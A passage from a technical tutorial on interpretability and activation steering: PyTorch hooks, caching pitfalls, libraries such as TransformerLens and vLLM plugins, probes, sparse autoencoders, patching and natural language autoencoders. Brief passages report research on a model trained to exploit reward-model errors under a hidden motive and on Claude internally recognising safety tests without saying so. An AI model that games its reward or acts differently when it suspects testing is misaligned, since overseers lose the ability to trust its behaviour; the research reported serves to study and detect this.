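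Removing a hook halfway through a reply leaves the effects of its edits in the cache. The later blocks have already stored keys and values computed from the edited stream, and new tokens still attend to them. If an edit applies only to the newest position and the program runs without a cache, each pass recomputes the earlier positions without the edit, so the same hook can give different text with and without the cache.

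When an edit applies at every position, greedy decoding should give the same text with `use_cache=True` and `use_cache=False`, unless rounding changes the choice between nearly tied tokens. Each new condition in an experiment should start with an empty cache. Shared servers need more care because some inference engines reuse stored keys and values across requests that begin with the same text. Sending the same ordinary request before and after a steered one that shares its opening tests whether the edit has leaked into later requests.

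**Block numbering.** A paper's "layer 6" might mean `h[5]` or `h[6]`. With `output_hidden_states=True`, Transformers returns 13 tensors for GPT-2's 12 blocks. `hidden_states[0]` is the stream before the first block, so `hidden_states[6]` is the output of `h[5]`. Comparing `saved[0]` with `hidden_states[6]` confirms this. The last tensor comes after the final normalisation, so it doesn't match the last block's raw output.

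A chat template adds tokens that the user never typed. If the program applies the template first and tokenizes the resulting text afterward, the tokenizer may add a second start marker. The last token of a formatted prompt usually belongs to the template, so the vector at `h[:, -1]` usually comes from a template token in a formatted prompt but from the user's own text in a plain one. Decoding the first and last few token IDs shows both problems.

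Hooks stay attached until they are removed, so running the same notebook cell twice attaches two hooks and doubles the steering strength. An exception can also skip the line that removes a hook, so the code above puts that line in a `finally` block. After each experiment, the logits should match `base` again.

Exact equality is sometimes too strict a test. Yu and colleagues tested Qwen3-0.6B in the inference engine vLLM and found that observing most HookPoint positions left the output identical to the last bit. Observing queries and keys changed the output slightly in 16-bit arithmetic, but not in 32-bit, because the hook made the program round and store values it would otherwise have passed straight to the next operation.

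Mixture-of-experts models can magnify small numerical differences, because a tiny change may send a token to another expert. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports a standard deviation of about 0.002 for the errors in Mixtral's logits in half precision. Measuring how much the logits vary without an edit gives a sensible tolerance for these models.

### Four libraries

Libraries for this work handle much of the naming, attaching and removing, and they differ mainly in how the user describes an intervention.

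| Library | How the user describes an intervention | Version |
|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | a function attached to a named hook point | 3.1.0, by April 2026 |
| pyvene | a dictionary that lists locations and changes | 0.1.8, May 2025 |
| nnsight | ordinary Python inside a tracing block | 0.8.4, November 2026 |
| Penzai | a rewrite of the model as a data structure | 0.2.5, April 2025 |

TransformerLens gives the same component the same name in every model. The output of the sixth block is `blocks.5.hook_out`, whether the model is GPT-2 or Llama:

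```
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers(name)
out = bridge.run_with_hooks(
    text, fwd_hooks=[("blocks.5.hook_out", lambda h, hook: h + alpha * v)])
```

TransformerLens removes the hook after the call. Up to version 2, its developers gave modules standard names by rewriting every architecture in their own code. Larson (2026) explains in *TransformerLens 3.0* that each new architecture took a lot of work and that any difference from the Hugging Face version could introduce a bug. Version 3 keeps the Hugging Face model and adds an adapter that maps its modules to the standard names. At its release in April 2026, version 3 covered 48 architectures and about 9,000 models.

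That release also changed the default activations and logits. The older `HookedTransformer` class merged the learned scale of each normalisation into the next matrix and centred some weights. Both steps leave the token probabilities the same but change some activations and can shift the logits. The new class keeps the raw weights, so its results match those from Transformers. Someone using a probe or threshold from an older project may need to call `enable_compatibility_mode()` to restore the old values.

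*pyvene: A Library for Understanding and Improving PyTorch Models via Interventions* (2024) describes a library in which users write interventions as a dictionary. Each entry specifies a place in the model and a change to make there. Users can combine several entries, run them in sequence or apply them at particular steps of generation. The changes can also contain numbers learned through training. Other people can download the saved dictionary through Hugging Face and run the same experiment.

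An nnsight user writes the edit as if the activation already existed:

```
from nnsight import TransformersModel

lm = TransformersModel(name, dispatch=True)
with lm.trace(text):
    lm.transformer.h[5].output[:] += alpha * v
    result = lm.output.logits.save()
```

The library runs these lines when the network reaches the relevant module, so they have to follow the order of the computation. Values disappear after the block unless the user calls `.save()`. In the "truth" and "lie" example, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues needed six lines with a PyTorch hook and three with nnsight. They designed the library to turn an experiment into a graph of operations that a program can store or send elsewhere. With `remote=True`, the same code runs on NDIF, a shared research service.

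Penzai works with JAX, an alternative to PyTorch, and represents the model as a tree of data. The user selects parts of the tree, for example every nonlinear function, and inserts a new layer after each one. This creates a changed copy and leaves the original model's structure alone, so the user doesn't have to remove a hook afterward. However, Penzai uses its own transformer code and can load weights only for Gemma, Llama, Mistral and the GPT-NeoX family, which includes Pythia.

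For a new project on a recent model, TransformerLens and nnsight are the safer choices because their developers are still updating them. DepScope's *transformer-lens* (2026) listed version 3.1.0 less than two weeks after the 3.0 announcement. The current versions of pyvene and Penzai came out in spring 2025, according to PyPI (2025) and Penzai (2025). Plain PyTorch hooks are still good for a single edit, and they help check what a library does.

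### Why fast engines hide the layers

Most companies that serve open-weight models to many users run them in an inference engine such as vLLM rather than in Transformers. The engine gains much of its speed by avoiding the pauses that hooks need.

Ordinary PyTorch code sends operations to the graphics processor (GPU) one at a time from Python. vLLM can record a sequence of operations as a CUDA graph and replay it without returning to Python. The recording doesn't include Python hooks, so vLLM has to use slower, step-by-step execution to run them.

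Engines also merge operations. FlashAttention, a widely used method for computing attention, works through the positions in small pieces and never stores the full table of attention shares, so a hook can't read it. Yu and colleagues could not reach the attention scores without changing the GPU code.

Memory is another constraint. Schmitt-Ulms calculates in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* that the residual stream at four layers of Qwen3-8B takes up 268 megabytes for a text of about 8,000 tokens. The engine would otherwise use that space for the keys and values of other requests.

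These obstacles can all be worked around. Yu and colleagues built a system, DMI-Lib, that includes the copying step in the CUDA graph, puts the copies in a separate area of GPU memory, and moves them to the main processor while the network keeps running. It slowed batch jobs by 0.4 to 6.8 percent and a moderately busy server by about 6 percent. If activations arrive faster than the connection between the GPU and the main processor can carry them, the program has to make the model wait or skip some requests.

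### What vLLM and llama.cpp allow

vLLM has had its own way to read hidden states, the residual-stream vectors after chosen layers, since version 0.18.0. It grew out of speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them together. Some draft models take the large model's hidden states as input, so vLLM already had a route for delivering them. Schmitt-Ulms describes a dummy draft model that uses this route but proposes nothing useful. It stores the hidden states where a real model would keep its keys and values, and another component writes them to a safetensors file.

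This feature can save hidden states but not change them, and it saves them only for the prompt. To study a finished reply, a user can send the prompt and reply together as a new prompt and ask for one more token. The layer numbers need checking here too, because Schmitt-Ulms's example for Qwen3-8B specifies layer 36, but Transformers numbers the model's 36 blocks from 0 to 35.

vLLM Hook, a plugin from IBM Research, can alter activations as well as read them. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Hook v1*, describe three built-in tools, which save hidden states, save queries and keys, and add steering vectors. A configuration file lists the layers and positions, so one person can find the useful components in Transformers and another can apply them on a server. By default the plugin builds its operations into the CUDA graphs. It gets around the missing attention table by saving the queries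 and keys and calculating the attention shares afterwards.

IBM's *vLLM.hook* compares an earlier version of the plugin with vLLM's own feature. When a user needs only the last token's hidden state, the plugin is faster and its delay doesn't grow with prompt length. When a user needs the hidden states of all tokens, the two give equivalent numbers, but vLLM's feature uses memory that would otherwise be available for stored keys and values.

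Ko and Chen (2026) surveyed more than 600 papers from six AI conferences between 2023 and June 2026 in *vLLM.hook* to show how much research these engines exclude. They counted 12.23 percent as possible with vLLM's own hidden-state route and 100 percent as possible with vLLM Hook. Both help maintain the plugin, and their slides don't explain how they chose or classified the papers. The low figure is plausible, since vLLM's route can't change an activation or return attention. The 100 percent probably refers to what a programmer could build with the plugin, because its three built-in tools can't cover every method in those papers.

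llama.cpp, an engine popular on personal computers, offers a narrower form of access. Its `--control-vector` option loads a file of steering vectors and adds them to the residual stream, and related options set the strength and the range of layers. The user needs no Python and no hook, but has to create the vectors beforehand, and the option doesn't return any activations.

vLLM-Lens, a plugin from the UK AI Security Institute, reads and steers the residual stream in models too large for one machine. vLLM processes tokens from many requests in the same pass, so the plugin has to find the rows that belong to each request and edit only those. Users pass their steering vectors in vLLM's sampling parameters, the same object that holds temperature and top-p. The plugin takes the vectors out and applies them inside the layers, before the engine has any logits to sample from.

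## Reading a model's internal states

For one token in GPT-2, a hook on the sixth block returns 768 numbers, with no hint of what they mean. Methods for interpreting such numbers can support three different claims:

- Some information is present in the activation. From the numbers alone, someone could work out that the text is in French, for example.
- The model uses that information. If the numbers no longer indicated French, the output would change.
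- A human label for the information is right. The numbers track French, rather than accented letters or mentions of Paris.

A model's activations can contain information that the model doesn't use. For example, an activation computed from a French text will usually contain traces of the text's spelling, whether or not a later layer uses them.

### The logit lens

The network applies its unembedding only to the last residual-stream vector. The logit lens applies it to an earlier one, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

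logits after block l = U × norm(h after block l)

Here U is the unembedding and norm is the final normalisation. For the vector that the `read` hook saved after GPT-2's sixth block, the code is:

```
h = saved[0][0, -1]
scores = model.lm_head(model.transformer.ln_f(h))
print(tok.decode([scores.argmax().item()]))
```

Suppose the toy model's stream is (0.2, 0.6) before the last layer. The lens gives "good" a score of 0.4, "fine" 0.8 and "bad" 1.2. The last layer then adds (0.8, −0.1), which produces the final vector (1, 0.5) and gives "good" the highest score. In a real model, applying the lens after every block shows where the ranking changes.

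The logit lens needs no training, but it can show only what a single token can express. The unembedding was trained on the last layer's output, so it may miss the same information when an early layer represents it in a different direction. Tuned versions of the lens learn a correction for each layer.

A clear reading is evidence that information about a token is present, but not that the model uses it, because later layers can cancel the signal, as the toy model's last layer does with "bad". An unclear reading provides little evidence either way.

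### Linear probes

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property from activations. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes

p(yes) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where h is the activation, w is a learned vector of the same length and b is a learned number. The researcher collects activations from labelled texts, adjusts w and b until the predictions fit the labels, and tests the probe on new texts. The language model's own weights stay fixed. The vector w is a direction, and the probe measures how far the activation points along it.

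A probe with 768 adjustable numbers may reach high accuracy by memorising which words go with which label, even if the model's activations don't encode the property. A control task measures how well the probe can memorise. The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same each time the word appears, and trains an identical probe on those labels. If the probe scores 92 percent on the real property and 88 percent on the random labels, memorisation could explain most of its success. A control score of 55 percent would be much better evidence that the activations encode the property.

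A probe shows only that information is present in a model's activations. To test whether the model uses that information, a researcher has to change the activations. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) did this with Llama-3.3-70B to study how models respond to pressure against their trained values. A linear probe predicted which kind of response the model would give with 87 percent accuracy before it generated anything. Adding the probe's direction to the residual stream raised the rate of the behaviour from 0 to 86 percent. Removing the direction cut the natural rate by more than half, while a random direction of the same length had no effect. Some of the behaviour remained after the removal, so the direction probably isn't its only cause.

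### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only properties the researcher has labels for, whereas a sparse autoencoder searches for features without labels. It learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. The dictionary has to be large because, according to the superposition hypothesis, models represent more features than their vectors have dimensions. Features then overlap, and individual entries of the vector have no clear meaning.

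The autoencoder's computation and training objective are:

```
f    = max(0, E h + c)           how active each feature is
ĥ    = D f + d                   the rebuilt activation
loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × sum(f)
```

Training adjusts E, c, D and d. Each column of D is one feature's direction. The first term of the loss penalises inaccurate copies, the second penalises active features, and λ sets the balance between them. Some versions limit the number of active features instead of using the second term.

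The dictionary partly determines what counts as a feature. The toy model's vector (1, 0.5) is the direction (1, 0) at strength 1 plus (0, 1) at strength 0.5, for a total strength of 1.5. If the dictionary also contains a direction of length 1 along (1, 0.5), that feature alone can rebuild the vector at strength 1.12. The penalty therefore favours the single feature, even if the network computes with the other two.

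People or language models then label each feature by looking for what the texts that activate it most strongly have in common. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that training never rewards features for being readable. They add that a label is usually tested by how well it predicts the feature's activity on other texts, and that this test can't distinguish a correct label from one that merely correlates with the feature.

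Changing a feature is a stronger test. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature labelled "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed it and activated a California feature instead, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This supports all three claims, because the answer changed as expected from the labels. The features came from a second network trained to imitate Claude, but the researchers measured the effect in Claude itself.

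Sparse autoencoders can also miss a concept altogether. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an audit at Anthropic in which AI agents had to find a model's hidden motive. The company had trained the model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, to exploit errors in a reward model, the system that scores answers during training. The sparse autoencoder, trained on general text, had features for individual habits such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for reward-model errors. Access to it didn't reliably help the agents.

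### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether the model uses an activation, and it needs no label for what the activation contains. It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the researcher gives the model a prompt and saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher changes the prompt so that the expected output is different, keeping the number of tokens the same.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but a hook replaces one activation with its value from the clean run.

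If the output moves back towards the clean answer, that activation carries something that matters for the difference between the prompts.

Suppose that the toy model has a single layer with two attention heads, A and B. The clean prompt is "The soup was delicious. Overall, the meal was", and the corrupted prompt has "disgusting" in place of "delicious". Both end with the same word, so the stream at the last position starts from the same vector. The heads add their outputs to it:

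| Run | Start | Head A | Head B | Final vector | Logit of "good" | Logit of "bad" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (0.2, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.2) | (1.0, 0.5) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Corrupted | (0.2, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.7) | (0.1, 0.3) | (0.4, 1.2) | 0.8 | 2.4 | −1.6 |
| Corrupted, A restored | (0.2, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.3) | (0.9, 0.6) | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Corrupted, B restored | (0.2, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.7) | (0.2, 0.2) | (0.5, 1.1) | 1.0 | 2.2 | −1.2 |

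The effect size is the share of the lost difference that the patch recovers:

effect = (patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted)

For head A, this is (0.6 + 1.6) ÷ (1.0 + 1.6), or 85 percent. For head B, it is 15 percent. Restoring A raises the probability of "good" from 0.12 to 0.44, compared with 0.51 in the clean run. The two effects add up to 100 percent only because the toy model adds the heads' outputs. In a real network, later layers respond to the patch, so the effects of separate patches can add up to more or less than 100 percent.

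In GPT-2, this hook restores the output of a feed-forward part at the last position, where `clean` is the tensor saved from the same part in the clean run:

```
def restore(module, inputs, output):
    output = output.clone()
    output[:, -1] = clean[:, -1]
    return output
```

Repeating the test for every layer and position produces a map of where the relevant information travels.

Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. A head that raises the probability of an adjective after "was" produces the same output in both runs, so patching it has no effect. Even a large effect doesn't show what information a head carries. Head A could carry the customer's opinion, the word "delicious" itself or a prediction of the next word, and researchers need other pairs of prompts to distinguish these. Researchers can also put a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether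 the model's output depends on the activation it replaces. The effect may be small if another part of the network carries the same information.

### DISCOVER: editing a recovered structure

A list of active features doesn't record how they fit together. If the vector for a sentence were only the sum of the vectors for its words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same one. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether models keep such sentences apart by binding each element, or filler, to a position, or role. Their method, DISCOVER, approximates an activation as

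h ≈ W × (the sum of f ⊗ r over all filler–role pairs) + b

where f and r are learned vectors for a filler and a role. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in f by every number in r, so (1, 2) ⊗ (3, 1) gives 3, 1, 6 and 2. The matrix W and vector b turn the summed products into a vector of the right length. In this scheme, "cats" as subject and "cats" as object add different vectors.

The researchers applied the method to GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, Python code and sentence rewriting. They chose the roles for each task by hand. For each of 25 layers, they trained the vectors to match the model's activations, assuming that each token's activation represents that token and all earlier ones in the problem. They then replaced the model's activations for the whole problem with the output of the formula. In every task, accuracy stayed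 within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's.

To edit one part of the structure, they subtracted the vector for one filler–role pair and added the vector for another, at every affected token and layer. In the problem −2 + 3 × −4, for example, replacing 3 with 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34. Such edits gave the predicted answer 97.8 percent of the time. Moving an adjective from the object of a sentence to its subject worked in 98.0 percent of cases, and moving a prepositional phrase in 89.2 percent. The average success rate was 90.3 percent over 31 kinds of edit, with 100 examples of each.

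DISCOVER uses a hypothesis about what an activation means to calculate how to change it, whereas activation patching copies an activation from another run. A successful edit is therefore evidence that the hypothesis is correct and that the model uses the activation. McCoy and colleagues also checked whether the edits changed grammatical structure or just word order. They compared pairs of edits that moved an adjective between the same two word positions but between different grammatical roles. The edit meant for the sentence being tested worked 94 to 100 percent of the time, and the edit meant for the other sentence worked 0 to 61 percent.

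They found similar structure in the activations of seven language models at the full stop after a sentence or list. But a separately trained decoder read the edited vectors in those tests, so they show that the structure is present, not that the language models use it. The only evidence that a large language model uses the structure comes from GPT-OSS.

The tasks were also short and built from templates, so the roles could be specified in advance. Extending the method to open-ended conversation would require a way to discover them automatically. The formula may contain more information than the model does, since a good fit requires only that it include whatever the model relies on. It also describes the finished activations, not how the layers compute them. The GPT-OSS experiments took a little over 3,000 GPU hours.

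### Describing activations in words

Some newer methods train a language model to describe activations in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train models, called oracles, that take another model's activations as part of their input and answer questions about them. In one test, the other model had learned to help a user guess the word "tree" without ever saying it. The oracle's answers included both the secret word and the aim of the game.

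*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the oracle read anything beyond the text. An oracle can also answer wrongly when the information is present in the activation but the oracle can't put it into words, a distinction drawn in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026). The oracle's stated confidence is a poor guide too. In tests on steered oracles, *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that their stated confidence did not reflect uncertainty in the activations.

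Natural language autoencoders describe an activation in text without being given a question about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two copies of a model together. One, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the other, the reconstructor, turns the paragraphs back into an activation. The verbalizer's reward rises as the rebuilt activation gets closer to the original. Training both copies first on summaries written by Claude keeps the descriptions readable. In three Claude models, the rebuilt activations captured 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the originals.

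Anthropic used the method when early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case that ended in a Russian reply, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any. This led the researchers to check the training data, where they found English translations of prompts paired with untranslated replies.

However, the descriptions contain many errors. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open-weight models. One AI judge used only the description to answer questions about features of the original text, such as its topic or tense. Another compared each claim in the description with the text.

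| Model described | Questions answered correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 76.4% |

The descriptions often get the theme right but invent the details. For a text that gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description correctly said that a real name was given but offered three wrong names. The last column somewhat overstates the errors about the activation itself, because a network can compute something that the text never states. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training, but when Lek and colleagues retrained three autoencoders, the rate rose as reconstruction improved.

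The reconstructor can't reliably detect such errors. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the true description of an activation always scored better than descriptions of other activations. But it scored better than a fluent version of itself with one, two or four claims made false only 56 to 64 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Šekrst and Geld explain that this can happen because a description needs only enough information to identify the activation, not a correct explanation of what the activation does.

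Extra training can reduce the errors. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final phase in which an AI judge rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. This substantially improved accuracy on claims the judge could check. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For existing autoencoders, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend trusting general themes more than details, especially themes that recur at several neighbouring tokens.

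### What output probabilities leave out

GPT-2 computes its 50,257 logits from a normalised final vector of 768 numbers, so someone with all the logits can normally recover that vector. Most of the information missing from the output is in earlier layers and positions.

Claude Opus 4.6 continued "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, the next-token probabilities cover only the first word of the new line, but the autoencoder's description of the activation there already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and made matching changes elsewhere in it. They converted both versions back into activations and added the difference between them to the model's residual stream. When this addition was strong enough, no second line ended in "rabbit", and about half ended in "mouse"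 or "house".

Activations can also reveal more than the model reports when asked. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B for the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. With almost all of the 32 phrasings they tried, it answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so a stronger model may not need the activations.

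Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised safety and capability tests as tests. The descriptions indicated such recognition in more than 5 percent of transcripts for 10 of 16 tests. In seven of those 10, the model never mentioned it in its output. The rate was 4 percent in transcripts of ordinary coding work. Making the test prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use, but argue that it could represent artificial wording or a familiar format instead of a belief about being tested.

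### Readable signals that may do nothing

Any activation computed from a text contains a lot of information about that text, which a good enough probe can recover, but none of that information need affect the output. In the toy model, for example, adding (0.5, 0.5) to the final vector raises all three logits by 1, which leaves every probability the same. If the model stored the language of the text in that direction, a probe could read it perfectly, but it would have no effect on the next word.

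Evidence from larger models gives this objection some support. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) gave AI agents access to activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or natural language autoencoders and asked them to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. On 1,294 cases from Gemma-3-27B, agents with these tools did between 0.012 worse and 0.004 better than agents with only the transcript, on a score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. None of the differences was distinguishable from zero. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) found that reconstructing activations more accurately does not necessarily reproduce the model's behaviour more accurately.

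These results are a reason not to assume that a readable signal explains a model's behaviour, but they don't rule out that activations sometimes explain it. The interventions on Llama's probe direction, Claude's "Texas" feature and GPT-OSS's sentence structure all changed the output in the predicted way.

Adding a strong vector shows that the network can respond to a signal, but not that the signal normally drives the behaviour, because the addition may produce activations that no text would produce. Removing a signal that arose naturally gives more convincing evidence if the behaviour becomes rarer and a random change of the same size has no effect. A failed intervention is also hard to interpret. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the whole activation at the line break with the "mouse" version, Claude Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. The same replacement consistently worked in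 Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

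## Changing activations while the model runs

Activation steering pushes the model's internal state in a chosen direction while it processes a text. At some point in the network, the program replaces the activation h with

h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. The `add` hook does this at every position after one GPT-2 block.

In the toy model, the last residual vector is h = (1, 0.5), and "good" has the highest logit. With v = (−1, 1) and α = 0.5, the vector becomes (0.5, 1). "Bad" now leads with a logit of 2.0, so greedy decoding picks it. No temperature could do this. Other strengths give these results:

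| α | Logit of "good" | Logit of "fine" | Logit of "bad" | Probability of "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.19 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.79 |

No steering vector can raise the logit for "fine" above both of the others, but a logit bias could. The unembedding row for "fine" is the average of the other two rows, so its logit is always the average of theirs.

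The toy edit comes after the last layer, so its effect on each logit is fixed. In a real network, people usually steer at an earlier layer, so the effect also depends on the layers that follow. The same vector can then make "terrible" more likely in one sentence and "never again" more likely in another.

### The first steering vectors

In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) asked how much of a model's output one added vector could determine. They kept the weights of the model, the smallest GPT-2, fixed. For each target sentence, they started from a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent. At each step, they calculated how a small change to each number in the vector would affect the sentence's probability, then changed the numbers to raise that probability.

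They then gave the model only a start marker and the finished vector, and decoded greedily. This table shows how closely the output matched the target on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences on which 100 is a perfect match:

| Where they added the vector | At every step | At the first step only |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 34.0 | |
| Layer 6 of 12, after attention | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Layer 7, after the feed-forward part | 100.0 | 99.3 |
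| Just before the unembedding | 6.7 | |

Subramani and colleagues found that adding a single vector in the middle of the network was enough to make the model reproduce a whole sentence. The same method failed when they added the vector just before the unembedding, which they attributed to how little of the network remains after that point. Only one matrix is left, so the vector shifts a given token's logit by the same amount at every step, whatever the model has already written.

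They also averaged the vectors of 100 positive restaurant reviews and those of 100 negative ones, subtracted one average from the other, and added a multiple of the difference to the vector of a new sentence. "The desserts were very bland" stayed the same at multiples of 0.5 and 1.0 and became "the desserts were very tasty" at 1.5. When they steered toward negative sentiment instead, "the taste is excellent!" became a string of repetitions about bitter taste at 1.5 and "the taste is unpleasant" at 2.0.

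Every new sentence needed its own round of optimisation. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, avoided this with a method called Activation Addition, which needs no optimisation:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in the property of interest, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pad the shorter one so that both have the same number of tokens.
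2. Run the model on each prompt and save the residual stream at the input to one layer.
3. Subtract the second set of activations from the first, which gives one vector per token position.
4. Multiply the result by a strength and add it to the stream at the matching positions of the user's prompt, then let the model continue.

Without steering, GPT-2 XL (the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2) continued "I hate you because" with an insult. When steered with the "Love" minus "Hate" vector, it continued the same prompt with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

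Their main test used a vector for weddings, made by subtracting the activations for a blank prompt from the activations for "weddings". They added it at different layers and counted how many completions contained a wedding-related word. At the best layer, more than 90 percent did, compared with about 2 percent without steering. This measure is lenient because a single mention of a bride counts as success, even in clumsy text.

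In a second test, Turner and colleagues measured how well the model predicted existing sentences, using 300,000 web documents, half related to weddings. The steered model predicted wedding-related sentences better than the original did, and other sentences about as well. The vector therefore seems to have made wedding-related text more probable where it fits, rather than inserting the word at random.

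### Building a vector from many examples

The difference between two prompts contains everything that distinguishes them. "Love" and "Hate" differ in sentiment, but also in spelling, in how common they are and in the phrases that usually follow them. Averaging over many pairs keeps what the pairs have in common and cancels much of the rest:

v = the average of (activation on the positive text − activation on the negative text)

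"Positive" here means that the text has the property the vector should promote. For a vector that promotes complaints, the complaint is the positive text. Three such pairs in the toy model might give these activations:

| Pair | Complaint | Praise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.3, 1.4) | (1.2, 0.2) | (−0.9, 1.2) |
| 2 | (0.1, 0.9) | (1.3, 0.1) | (−1.2, 0.8) |
| 3 | (0.5, 1.3) | (1.4, 0.3) | (−0.9, 1.0) |
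| Average | | | (−1.0, 1.0) |

Rimsky and colleagues gave this approach the name Contrastive Activation Addition, and it remains a standard way to make a steering vector. In GPT-2 it takes a few lines, using the `read` and `add` hooks:

```
pairs = [("The soup was awful. Overall, the meal was",
          "The soup was superb. Overall, the meal was"),
         ("The staff were rude. Overall, the visit was",
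          "The staff were kind. Overall, the visit was")]   # and many more

def last(text):
    saved.clear()
    with torch.no_grad():
        model(**tok(text, return_tensors="pt"))
    return saved[0][0, -1]

handle = block.register_forward_hook(read)
v = torch.stack([last(a) - last(b) for a, b in pairs]).mean(dim=0)
handle.remove()

handle = block.register_forward_hook(add(v, 4.0))
```

Both texts in a pair end with the same word, so the difference comes from the earlier context. The code runs one text at a time, so it needs no padding. The strength of 4.0 is only a starting point.

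In *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026) used mean-difference vectors to change which programming language or library a model chose. In three open-weight code models, the vectors made the target choice much more common when the prompt included no preference. They often had some effect even when the prompt included a request for the opposite choice.

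Averaging can't remove a difference that all the pairs share. If every complaint in the set is longer than the text it's paired with, the vector will partly represent length.

A direction can also come from training. One source is the learned vector w of a linear probe, which Jalal-Kamali's work on Llama-3.3-70B used both to predict a behaviour and to cause it. Another is fine-tuning with methods such as LoRA and ReFT, which train a small addition to a frozen model. In their simplest form, each learns one direction in activation space.

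Directions that steer a model well aren't always good for detecting concepts in prompts. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) compared the two abilities on 11 tasks. Its detection test projects a prompt's last activation onto a direction and uses that single number to predict whether the prompt contains a concept. Directions from recursive feature machines, a kind of trained detector, were good for both detection and steering, while directions from LoRA and ReFT were mainly good for steering. A vector can therefore produce a behaviour without matching how the model represents the concept in ordinary text.

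### Layer, position and strength

People usually add a steering vector at a middle layer, but the best layer depends on the vector. Turner and colleagues found that middle layers generally worked best, but their wedding vector had its greatest effect at layer 6 of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers and already worked at the first. This may be because a topic closely tied to one word needs little processing before the model can use it.

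More abstract concepts appear in later layers. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who had taken either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol and felt great. The two versions scored similarly along a direction for "terrified" in the early layers, but the dangerous dose scored much higher in the later ones. Most of their experiments used a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

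Steering several layers avoids having to choose one, but the additions accumulate. If a program adds a vector of length 1 after each of 32 blocks and the vectors all point the same way, they shift the residual stream by a total of 32, not counting any resulting change in the layers' own outputs.

Activation Addition edits only the first few positions of the prompt, but the edit still affects the reply through the stored keys and values. Other methods add the vector at every position, including each new token, so they keep steering the model throughout a long answer.

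Unlike a temperature setting, an edit can also apply to only part of a prompt. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and steered only at the tokens that described half of the activities. Steering with the "blissful" vector raised those activities by an average of 212 points on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess, and steering with the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303.

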